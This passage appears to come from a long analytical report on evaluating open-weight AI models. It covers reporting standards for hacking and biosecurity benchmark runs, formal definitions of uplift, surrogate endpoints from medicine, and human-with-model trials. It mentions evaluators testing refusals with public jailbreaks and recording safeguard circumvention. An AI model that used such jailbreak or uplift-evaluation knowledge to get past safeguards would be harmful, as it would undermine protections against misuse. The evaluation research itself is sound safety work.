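For the July figure, CAISI says it rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and adjusted the agent to match the public version closely. It turned on the AutoNudge option and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint note has no equivalent details and doesn't specify whether the institutes ran GLM-5.2 again or rescored the earlier runs, so the published records don't explain the difference.

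Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it ranks above GLM-5.2 whichever GLM-5.2 score is used, but the discrepancy changes the size of its lead. K3 is 8 points ahead on the joint note's figures and 10.6 points ahead if CAISI's July figure is used. Using the July figure could make a plot of open-weight models' progress noticeably steeper. Comparing K3 with the 24% is safer, because the institutes present those two scores as results from the same set of evaluations.

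### Refusals in one test and none in another

SaferAI saw no refusals from GLM-5.2, while CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests. Both findings can be right because the two evaluators asked the model for different things.

CAISI wrote 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, so a legitimate researcher might have made the same requests. The evaluators also accessed the model in different ways.

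In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working exploits without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI ran the model itself both times, so a change of host can't explain the difference. The wording and form of the request evidently have a large effect on their own.

The difference in refusals also seems to be the opposite of what the route would cause. A filter on Z.ai's service would tend to add refusals, yet SaferAI, which used that service, saw none. The route could still have affected the results, because a hidden instruction could in principle have made the model more willing to help. Sending CAISI's 30 requests to Z.ai's API and SaferAI's tasks to CAISI's servers would show whether it did.

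For now, "GLM-5.2 refuses nothing" and "GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious requests" are both misleading summaries. A refusal rate needs to be reported with at least the type of request and the route used to access the model.

### What the reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It grades how well a report describes a test, and doesn't grade the test itself. Three of its criteria concern the model and how the evaluator ran it:

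- **Version.** The report identifies which versions the evaluator tested and whether any of them was identical to the one the developer released.
- **Safeguards.** It describes which safeguards were active and any attempts to get around them.
- **Elicitation.** It describes the prompts, tools and harness. Full credit also requires sampling parameters, such as temperature, and resource limits, such as the maximum number of tokens.

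None of the three criteria covers who hosted the model or the numerical precision at which it ran. This makes sense for a standard aimed mainly at developers, who normally test their own models on their own systems. The version criterion is also written for a model with one deployed version to compare with. An open-weight model can have a different deployed version for each person running it, so an outside evaluator could satisfy the checklist and still leave out the details that matter most for reproducing the result.

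Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to developers' reports on three closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Sixteen of the 23 were met, at least in part, by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation. But for any single test, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23.

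The developers' reports came out before STREAM did, so the three authors, who had all helped write the standard, were not testing compliance. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the typical report was probably worse.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology troubleshooting test VCT, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in its own all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used but didn't explain how the format might affect the scores, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

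Reed and colleagues graded developers, but their three criteria also allow a rough comparison of outside evaluators. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report would score well on safeguards and fairly well on elicitation, losing marks for omitting sampling values. Irregular's two short pages would get very little credit except for naming the model.

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard that sets what Charnock and colleagues call "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluators, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. They criticise it for not explaining concretely what kind of access each case requires. Published weights already meet the access condition, so the standard is more relevant to a case like Kimi K3 before its release, when the hosting arrangement limited which tests the institutes could run.

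The American government's guidance is still developing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

In July a group of governments built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should document the hosting provider and any known serving details, justify having safeguards on or off, and record the model version, the settings and the commit hash of their code. The hash identifies the test software, but the only identifier listed for the model is a "version", which an evaluator could take to mean the product name.

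The Network also warns that quantisation, engine bugs or a faulty template may degrade a model, especially when evaluators host it themselves. It suggests comparing results on an "exploratory" set of perhaps two to five questions with the developer's published scores. A model that scores 90% will get five out of five 59% of the time, and one degraded to 75% will still do so 24% of the time. A set that small will expose a server that returns nonsense, but it can't reliably detect a moderate loss of accuracy. CAISI reproduces whole benchmarks, which is a much better check.

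The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Most of the hacking tests that evaluators run on open-weight models are agentic, and a single-turn check gives these tests the least protection.

The institutes behind the guidance don't yet publish everything it asks evaluators to record. Britain and the United States both belong to the Network, but the joint note on Kimi K3, from the same month, doesn't name the provider. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report names the route, the safeguards and the harness but gives no commit hash for its code. Neither omission breaks the guidance, because evaluators can document these details internally without publishing them, but readers can only use what is published.

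Even a complete record wouldn't guarantee an identical result. The Network points out that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how a host groups requests for processing. With a good record, a second evaluator can at least tell whether a different score came from a different set-up.

### A minimal record for one evaluation

The Network accepts that small evaluators can't do everything, but doesn't say what they should do first. Recording how they ran the model is an easy first step, because the evaluator's server already holds most of the information. The record below is for GLM-5.2's ExploitBench result in CAISI's July report. Blank entries are details CAISI didn't publish.

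| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | CAISI |
| Model | GLM-5.2 |
| Source of weights | Hugging Face |
| Revision or file hash | |
| Precision | FP8 |
| Route | CAISI's own cloud servers |
| Hardware | H200, B200 and B300 processors |
| Inference software and version | |
| Chat template and tool parser | |
| Sampling and length settings | Developer's recommendations, maximum reasoning |
| Values of those settings | |
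| Safeguards | Trained-in refusals active |
| Benchmark | ExploitBench, 41 flaws, rebuilt in Inspect with AutoNudge on |
| Commit hash of test code | |
| Harness | Inspect's ReAct agent, adjusted to match the public version |
| Budget | 300 messages per task |
| Attempts per task | |
| Dates of the runs | |
| Single-turn validation | Developer's GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 scores reproduced |
| Validation with tools | |
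| Result | 21.4% of available flags, standard error 0.9 points |

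## When a test score can stand in for an effect on people

GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% on ExploitBench would describe only what the model did by itself, even if CAISI published every detail missing from its record for the model. Writing uplift as a formula makes it easier to see what such a score leaves out.

### Defining uplift

Let Yᵢ(1) be how well person i does on a task with the model, and Yᵢ(0) how well the same person does without it. Y could be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or it could be a grade or a time. The model's effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both values, because a person who has already done the task with help can't then attempt it for the first time without help. Trials therefore estimate the average over a population:

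uplift = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

If researchers randomly choose who gets the model, the two groups will be alike on average. The control group's results then show roughly how the other group would have done without the model.

Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers that name because "uplift" implies improvement, and access to a model can also make people worse at a task. It asks researchers to specify the population, treatment, comparator and outcome before collecting data, since changing any of these can change the result. For example, if half the participants never open the model, the average effect of having access will be smaller than the average effect on those who use it. An average near zero can also hide large gains for some people and losses for others.

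*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how specific the definitions need to be. The study, for Amazon, covers planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It defines a "non-expert" in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but hasn't completed a degree in the field, and the comparison group has a conventional search engine. It measures help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with revising an existing one, since a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

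Uplift is the difference between how well people do on average with the model, E[Y(1)], and without it, E[Y(0)]. A benchmark score is neither of these. Testing the model can't reveal E[Y(0)], because that result doesn't involve the model. E[Y(1)] depends on the user as well as the model's ability, unless the model does the whole job itself. Benchmarks such as VCT also report human experts' scores, but these don't supply E[Y(0)] either, because the experts usually aren't the people whose uplift is in question.

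### From a score to an outcome

Consider someone who tries a task once and may consult a model. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- The person asks the right question 50% of the time.
- The model answers that question correctly 90% of the time.
- The person applies the correct answer 40% of the time.
- Otherwise the person falls back on their own resources and succeeds 10% of the time.

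The model's help leads to success with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. In the other 82% of cases the person has a 10% chance, so the overall success rate is

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.10 = 0.262

The person would have succeeded 10% of the time alone, so the uplift is 16.2 percentage points. With a model that is right 60% of the time instead, the success rate is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.208, and the uplift is 10.8 points. The two models' benchmark scores differ by 30 points, but their users' success rates differ by only 5.4 points.

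In general, if q is the chance of asking the right question, m the model's accuracy, a the chance of applying the answer and b the chance of succeeding alone, then

uplift = qma(1 − b)

With these values of q, a and b, uplift is 0.18 × m, so even a perfect model would add only 18 points. Raising the chance that people apply a correct answer from 40% to 80% would increase the first model's uplift to 32.4 points without changing its score.

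The formula assumes that wrong answers do no harm, which is generous. Now suppose people apply wrong answers as often as right ones, and fail whenever they do. They act on the model's answer with probability qa, and their chance of success in those cases is m instead of b. The formula becomes

uplift = qa(m − b)

A novice who succeeds 10% of the time alone still gains 16 percentage points from the 90% model. A specialist who succeeds 80% of the time alone gains 2 points from the 90% model and loses 4 with the 60% model. The 60% model therefore raises the novice's success rate and lowers the specialist's, even though its benchmark score is the same for both.

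In both formulas, m must also be the model's accuracy on the questions people ask. If people mostly need help with unusual problems that the benchmark leaves out, the benchmark score is the wrong value for m.

Longer projects can magnify a difference in success rates. Suppose a project has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. If help from a model raises the success rate of each step from 60% to 70% (also invented figures), the share of people who complete the project more than doubles, from 7.8% (0.6⁵) to 16.8% (0.7⁵).

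A sixth step that the model can't help with, such as delicate manual work that succeeds 10% of the time, would reduce those figures to 0.8% and 1.7%. The completion rate still doubles, but it rises by less than one percentage point. An increase that small would hardly matter for most purposes, but doubling the expected number of completed projects would matter a lot if each one could kill a great many people.

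### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. It can take years to find out whether a heart drug helps patients live longer, while a change in blood pressure shows up much sooner. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to collect.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. He turned this into two main conditions. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, they are roughly

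P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. It fails if a treatment affects the outcome without going through the surrogate. The second condition means that the surrogate predicts the outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome satisfies only the second condition.

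A surrogate in this sense is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice points out that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate failing. Its premise was that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

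The drugs improved heart rhythm, the surrogate measure, but increased deaths, so they must have done harm in some other way. Anyone judging them by heart rhythm alone would have concluded that they worked.

CAST shows that a plausible mechanism and a good result on a surrogate aren't enough to show that a treatment helps patients. An AI model could have a similar problem if training raised its score on troubleshooting questions but made its answers too technical for novices to follow. CAST doesn't show that surrogates in general are useless, or that AI benchmarks mislead people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying the trial's findings to patients with heart conditions it never studied.

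### What validating a benchmark would take

An ordinary uplift trial of one model can't test Prentice's first condition, because the test requires comparing people who have the same score but received different treatments. Each patient in CAST had their own heart rhythm, but a benchmark score belongs to the model, so everyone in the treatment group has the same score and people in the control group have none.

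Medical statisticians also found the conditions difficult to use. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial usually has too little statistical power and that one necessary assumption is hard to verify. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers can instead compare many trials to see how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome.

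This approach suits AI benchmarks better. Trial j would contribute the model's benchmark score, Sⱼ, and the uplift that researchers measured in people, Uⱼ. Researchers could then fit a line through the results:

Uⱼ = α + βSⱼ + errorⱼ

Here β is the extra uplift that goes with each additional point of score. The size of the errors shows how far off a prediction for a new model might be. A benchmark could have a clearly positive β and still predict uplift poorly if the errors were large.

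Accurately fitting a line that relates benchmark scores to uplift would take many trials. If ten trials gave a correlation of 0.6 between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 0.89; with forty trials, from about 0.35 to 0.77. Testing several models against one control group would save money. The trials would have to include weak models as well as strong ones, because the slope is hard to estimate from a narrow range of scores. They would also need to cover different tasks and kinds of user, because the slope depends on how well people ask questions and apply the answers.

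Current evidence is far from sufficient for a test score to stand in for an effect on people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing the uplift estimates in existing studies, which range from written tests to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work, found a gap between benchmark performance and usefulness to novices.

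Researchers also disagree about what uplift trials are for. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, which is much stricter than the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial run with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, and recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour. Unlike a line fitted through trial averages, such descriptions could show whether people fail because they ask the wrong questions or because they can't apply the answers. However, an evaluator couldn't use them to estimate how much uplift to expect from a model that scores 56% on VCT.

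Even a well-validated benchmark could stop predicting uplift accurately. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. If they do, scores may rise faster than usefulness, and the earlier relationship between scores and uplift will then predict too much uplift. It might predict too little once models do most of the work themselves, because a user's failure to ask the right question would matter less.

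Open-weight models are well suited to this research. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a company may silently update a model during a trial, so that early and late participants use different systems. Researchers who download a model can keep the same checkpoint throughout the trial and use it again years later.

### What low and high scores rule out

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the evaluator tried hard to draw that ability out. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a capable agent can fail because it hits a rate limit or gets stuck on a badly designed button. In their experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, but a person had to step in once because the agent could no longer locate some login details. An automated test without that help might have recorded a failure.

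Some invented numbers show how much effort matters. An evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability will fail the test 95% of the time. If the evaluator makes little effort, a model with the ability will fail 40% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

With strong elicitation, a capable model might fail only 5% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or a 5% chance that a model that fails has the ability. This failure comes much closer to ruling out the ability than the first, which leaves a substantial chance that the model has it.

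For open-weight models, strong elicitation has to include fine-tuning (further training), as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Evaluators also need to decide how many attempts to allow. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only a user who can tell which one worked. Checking is often easy for computer code, but it can take weeks of laboratory work for a biological protocol. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before they design the test, since the right number of attempts depends on the attacker's time and money. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that several didn't describe the attacker at all.

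If a model scores higher than experts on troubleshooting questions, the lack of an expert adviser may no longer be a barrier. But people still have to notice what has gone wrong, describe it, choose between possible answers and do the work. In the Amazon study, specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift in only one of the four domains, radiological weapons.

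Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That is a fair warning against treating low scores as proof of safety, but the claim that tests can show danger is too strong for model-only benchmarks, at least where the danger depends on a person using the model. A high score there is a good reason to run a trial, and perhaps to take precautions in the meantime, but it doesn't show how much danger the model adds.

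### When a score understates uplift

Uplift can be larger than the model's benchmark score, because a person and a model can each be nearly useless alone and very effective together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a job has two halves. The person gets the first half right 95% of the time and the second half 5% of the time, and the model does the reverse. Either of them alone completes the job 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of the time. If each does the half they are good at, they complete it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. A model that scores 4.75% has then raised the person's success rate by 85.5 percentage points.

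Real tasks rarely divide so neatly, and people don't always know which part to give the model. But a hacker who could help GLM-5.2 past the step where it gets stuck would benefit in a similar way.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suggest that tests with a single question and answer may underestimate uplift, because people can spend hours conversing with several models, checking one against another and refining a plan. They also say such tests could overestimate uplift, and in their own trial, models working alone often did better than novices who had models to help them.

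A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong also doesn't measure gains in speed, such as a specialist solving a problem in two days instead of three weeks. Access to the model might also lead people to attempt things they would otherwise have thought were beyond them. Even a trial would miss this effect if it assigned everyone the same task and paid them to do it.

### Choosing the baseline

Uplift also depends on what people would use if they didn't have the model. The table extends the first invented example, in which people with the new model succeed 26.2% of the time. The older open-weight model is right 60% of the time. The closed model is as accurate as the new one but refuses half of all requests.

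| What people would otherwise use | Success rate without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 10.0% | 16.2 points |
| An older open-weight model | 20.8% | 5.4 points |
| A closed model with safeguards | 18.1% | 8.1 points |

All three uplifts are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with internet search shows how much the model helps someone who would otherwise have no AI. The older open-weight model is the baseline for marginal risk, which matters most to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights. The comparison with a safeguarded closed model shows what people gain from a model that doesn't refuse them. If they can easily get around the closed model's safeguards, that gain falls to zero in this example.

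Using the latest open-weight model as the baseline can hide how much small gains add up. If four successive releases each score four points higher than the one before, every developer can truthfully report that its own release added little, although together they added 16 points. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs that total, which only a comparison with the original baseline would show.

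The internet-only baseline is also getting harder to maintain. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid them by using Google's "Web" tab. McCaslin and colleagues warn that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, especially if they can earn a bonus for doing well. If 30% of the control group in the example secretly got the full benefit of the model, the measured uplift would fall from 16.2 points to 11.3, and the trial would underestimate the difference between having the model and having only a search engine.

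An easy task also limits how much uplift a trial can measure. In the trial run for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol. If 80% of people succeed without help, no model can raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. A small effect in such a trial is weak evidence of how much the model would help people with a harder task.

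Groups also start from different baselines. A lone novice may have only a search engine, while a state weapons programme has experienced staff and its own data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that well-resourced groups will gain less in relative terms, because they are already capable. But it says even a modest improvement could matter more for them, since they have the people and equipment to use it. A model that adds two percentage points to a well-equipped laboratory's chance of success could therefore be more dangerous than one that adds 16 points to a novice's.

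## Trials that give people and models the same questions

Researchers can measure how much of a model's ability reaches its users by giving the same questions to the model, to people with the model and to people without it. They have run such trials in biology, medicine and school subjects. People with a model usually scored lower than the model alone. They did far better than people without a model in one trial and no better in another.

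### Novices on biology questions

For a trial released in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models, usually on a single long computer task.

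The results on written questions come from only ten people. Each worked under both conditions, so differences in ability partly cancel out, but ten people can't represent novices in general.

Participants with models could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a range of others, and could compare the models' answers. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Participants also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report. All the models the study names are closed. Because the results combine all the models, they give no separate estimate of the uplift from open-weight models.

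The study's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, so 4.16 is probably one too. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, which is still a large effect.

The table gives scores, in per cent, for seven of the eight task sets. A cell is blank where the study shows the figure only in a chart or doesn't report it. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, and Long-Form Virology is a design exercise in several parts.

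| Task set | Tasks | Time limit per task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 60 | 1.5 hours | 5.1 | 27.7 | | 22.2 |
| HPCT | 40 | 1.5 hours | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | 31.0 |
| MBCT | 40 | 1.5 hours | | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | | 42.2 | 60.5 | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) | |
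| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 1 | 5 hours | 16.7 | 77.8 | | |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours | 58.2 | 53.4 | | |

On the eighth set, World Class Bio, novices had up to six hours per question and again did better with models. Long-Form Virology was the only set where models didn't help, and the small difference could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, so people without models already had the most important source. ABC-Bench had two other tasks. Models helped significantly with programming a laboratory robot, but nobody in either group scored any points on the DNA screening task.

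Under VCT's all-or-nothing scoring, 5.1% is little better than guessing. An hour and a half of internet searching apparently barely helped these novices, so there was a lot of room for a model to improve their scores.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, including VCT and HPCT. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these sets, so the result doesn't show that the novices would beat experts given the same time.

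### How far the models outscored their users

Models alone scored almost twice as high as the novices using them on MBCT, and 18 points higher on LAB-Bench. The two groups scored the same on HPCT, where refusals may have lowered the models' scores. SecureBio later found that Claude Opus 4 refused a substantial share of HPCT questions.

Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, because novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended tasks. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because the set had only 18 questions, with one participant each. A few participants also found questions from it posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

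Press coverage made the gap on VCT look especially large. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the novices' 28% with scores of 55% to 61% for "the latest models" alone. The novices had used different models, which scored lower on their own. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives 43.8% for o3 and 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks benchmark results, gives 37% for o4-mini and 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

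With the right models, the gap shrinks from about 30 points to between 3 and 16. It is 16 points for o3, the strongest of the four, and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled a third of the participants' messages.

Even these figures are approximate, because the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions. Two people worked on each question, so there were probably about 60 answers with models and 60 without. On 60 answers, a score of 27.7% has a standard error of

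√(0.277 × 0.723 / 60) ≈ 5.8 percentage points

The 10-point gap could therefore be due to chance, but the 16-point gap probably isn't. The true uncertainty is larger than this formula gives, though, because the same ten people supplied all the answers.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the UK from August to October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Each participant read one or two descriptions of a patient's symptoms, decided what the patient should do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind that decision.

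Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that would count as relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no AI model. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3, and Cohere has published those of Command R+ for non-commercial use, although the study ran Command R+ through Cohere's service. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

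By themselves, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose an action about as well as people with models did, and was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If people with models named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time. People using a model that was almost always right therefore seem to have ended up worse informed than they would have been with a web search.

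Neither Llama 3 users nor GPT-4o users differed significantly from the control group in the actions they chose, so there was no sign that Llama 3's open weights made a difference.

The transcripts show roughly where the information went missing. The table gives the percentage of cases with a relevant condition at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
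| Condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| User names it at the end | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The first loss, of 18 to 32 points, occurred because the model often received incomplete information or misinterpreted it. The second, between the conversation and the final answer, removed about half of what remained. Command R+ was the weakest model when tested alone but the most likely to mention a relevant condition to a user, so the ranking changed when people were involved.

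The scoring probably exaggerates the drop from 95% to a third. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that lists five conditions is more likely to be marked correct than a participant, who listed only 1.33 on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem because everyone had to pick a single option, and the models still outscored their users by at least 12 points on average.

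### Why the two trials differ

In the biology trial, novices with models scored more than five times as high on VCT as novices without them. In the medical trial, models didn't help. Several differences between the trials could explain why the results differed.

The medical scenarios involved common conditions such as pneumonia and hay fever, which people may recognise and can easily look up, so the control group was hard to outperform. But novices answering virology questions could find almost no useful information.

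The biology participants also had hours to question several models, and the company running the study paid them by the hour, while the medical participants received £2.25 each. VCT lists the possible answers, so a novice can ask a model about each one. People in the medical trial had to come up with the conditions themselves.

A model could therefore give its users a lot of uplift on specialist questions and none on everyday ones, even if it scored the same on both. The biology trial is much smaller than the other, but it is the better guide to misuse because the questions involved in misuse are more like virology questions than questions about hay fever.

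### An open-weight model that was less far behind with users

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-8b, a small open-weight model from Meta. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after talking to one of the models. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

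When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Its lead fell to 9 points when people used the model right away, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves.

GPT-4o was good at the mathematics, so its users lost accuracy mostly by asking incomplete or ambiguous questions. Llama's users asked poor questions too, but Llama made more mistakes, which users sometimes caught. Both models' users had the same baseline, so the difference in users' accuracy is also the difference in uplift. In this study, each 10-point lead in model-only accuracy corresponded to a lead of only 2 to 4 points in users' accuracy.

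If that result holds more widely, an open-weight model's lower benchmark score overstates how much worse its users do, and a new release that scores 10 points higher raises people's scores by much less than 10 points. But the comparison covers two models from 2024, and many people could partly answer the questions themselves. On virology questions, a novice would catch far fewer of a weak model's mistakes, so the model's weakness might lower the novice's score by more.

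Some of the accuracy gap between models and their users came from how benchmarks ask questions. The gap averaged 21 points when the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, but fell to 10 when they let the models answer freely. Evaluators could let models answer freely with almost no extra work.

Even when the model answered freely, its accuracy was a poor guide to which questions users would get right. The correlation between model and user accuracy on individual questions was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by chance. The correlation between the model's accuracy and how much it improved people's answers was lower still, at about 0.26.

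### Causes of the gap

People often leave out details the model needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the medical conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In a gallstones case, the user didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two other users sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a bleed around the brain, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. That detail may explain part of the difference, which Bean and colleagues treat as inconsistency in the model.

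This can't have been the main problem in the biology trial, because participants had the full question in writing and about 80% of those with access to models asked for a direct answer at some point.

People also struggle to recognise a good answer. The models in the medical trial suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than the 34% or so they would have got by picking from the models' suggestions at random. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that this is a general problem, because people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

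Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a model that is right more often than you are. Suppose novices accept a model's answer on a share r of questions and do no better than unaided novices on the rest. If the model's accuracy is m and theirs is b, their score is

rm + (1 − r)b

On VCT, b is 5.1% and the novices scored 27.7%, so r is 70% if m is Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy and 58% if m is o3's. The novices did about as well as they would have by copying the model on roughly two-thirds of the questions and working alone on the rest. Copying o3 on every question would probably have given them about 44% and taken much less work.

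Zhang and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Most participants with models tried to verify the answers, about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. That last result is only a correlation, and it could arise because people defer more on questions where the models plainly agree.

Some participants made the opposite mistake and relied on models too much. Novices who used models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. In the medical trial, one participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Advising everyone to trust models more would therefore be too simple, because users need to know how reliable the model is on the particular question, and novices usually don't know this.

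### Would better interfaces, practice or agents close it?

These trials used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and people are still learning how to work with AI. The gap could plausibly close as models get better at asking questions, users gain experience and agents take over more of the work, though the evidence for this is mixed.

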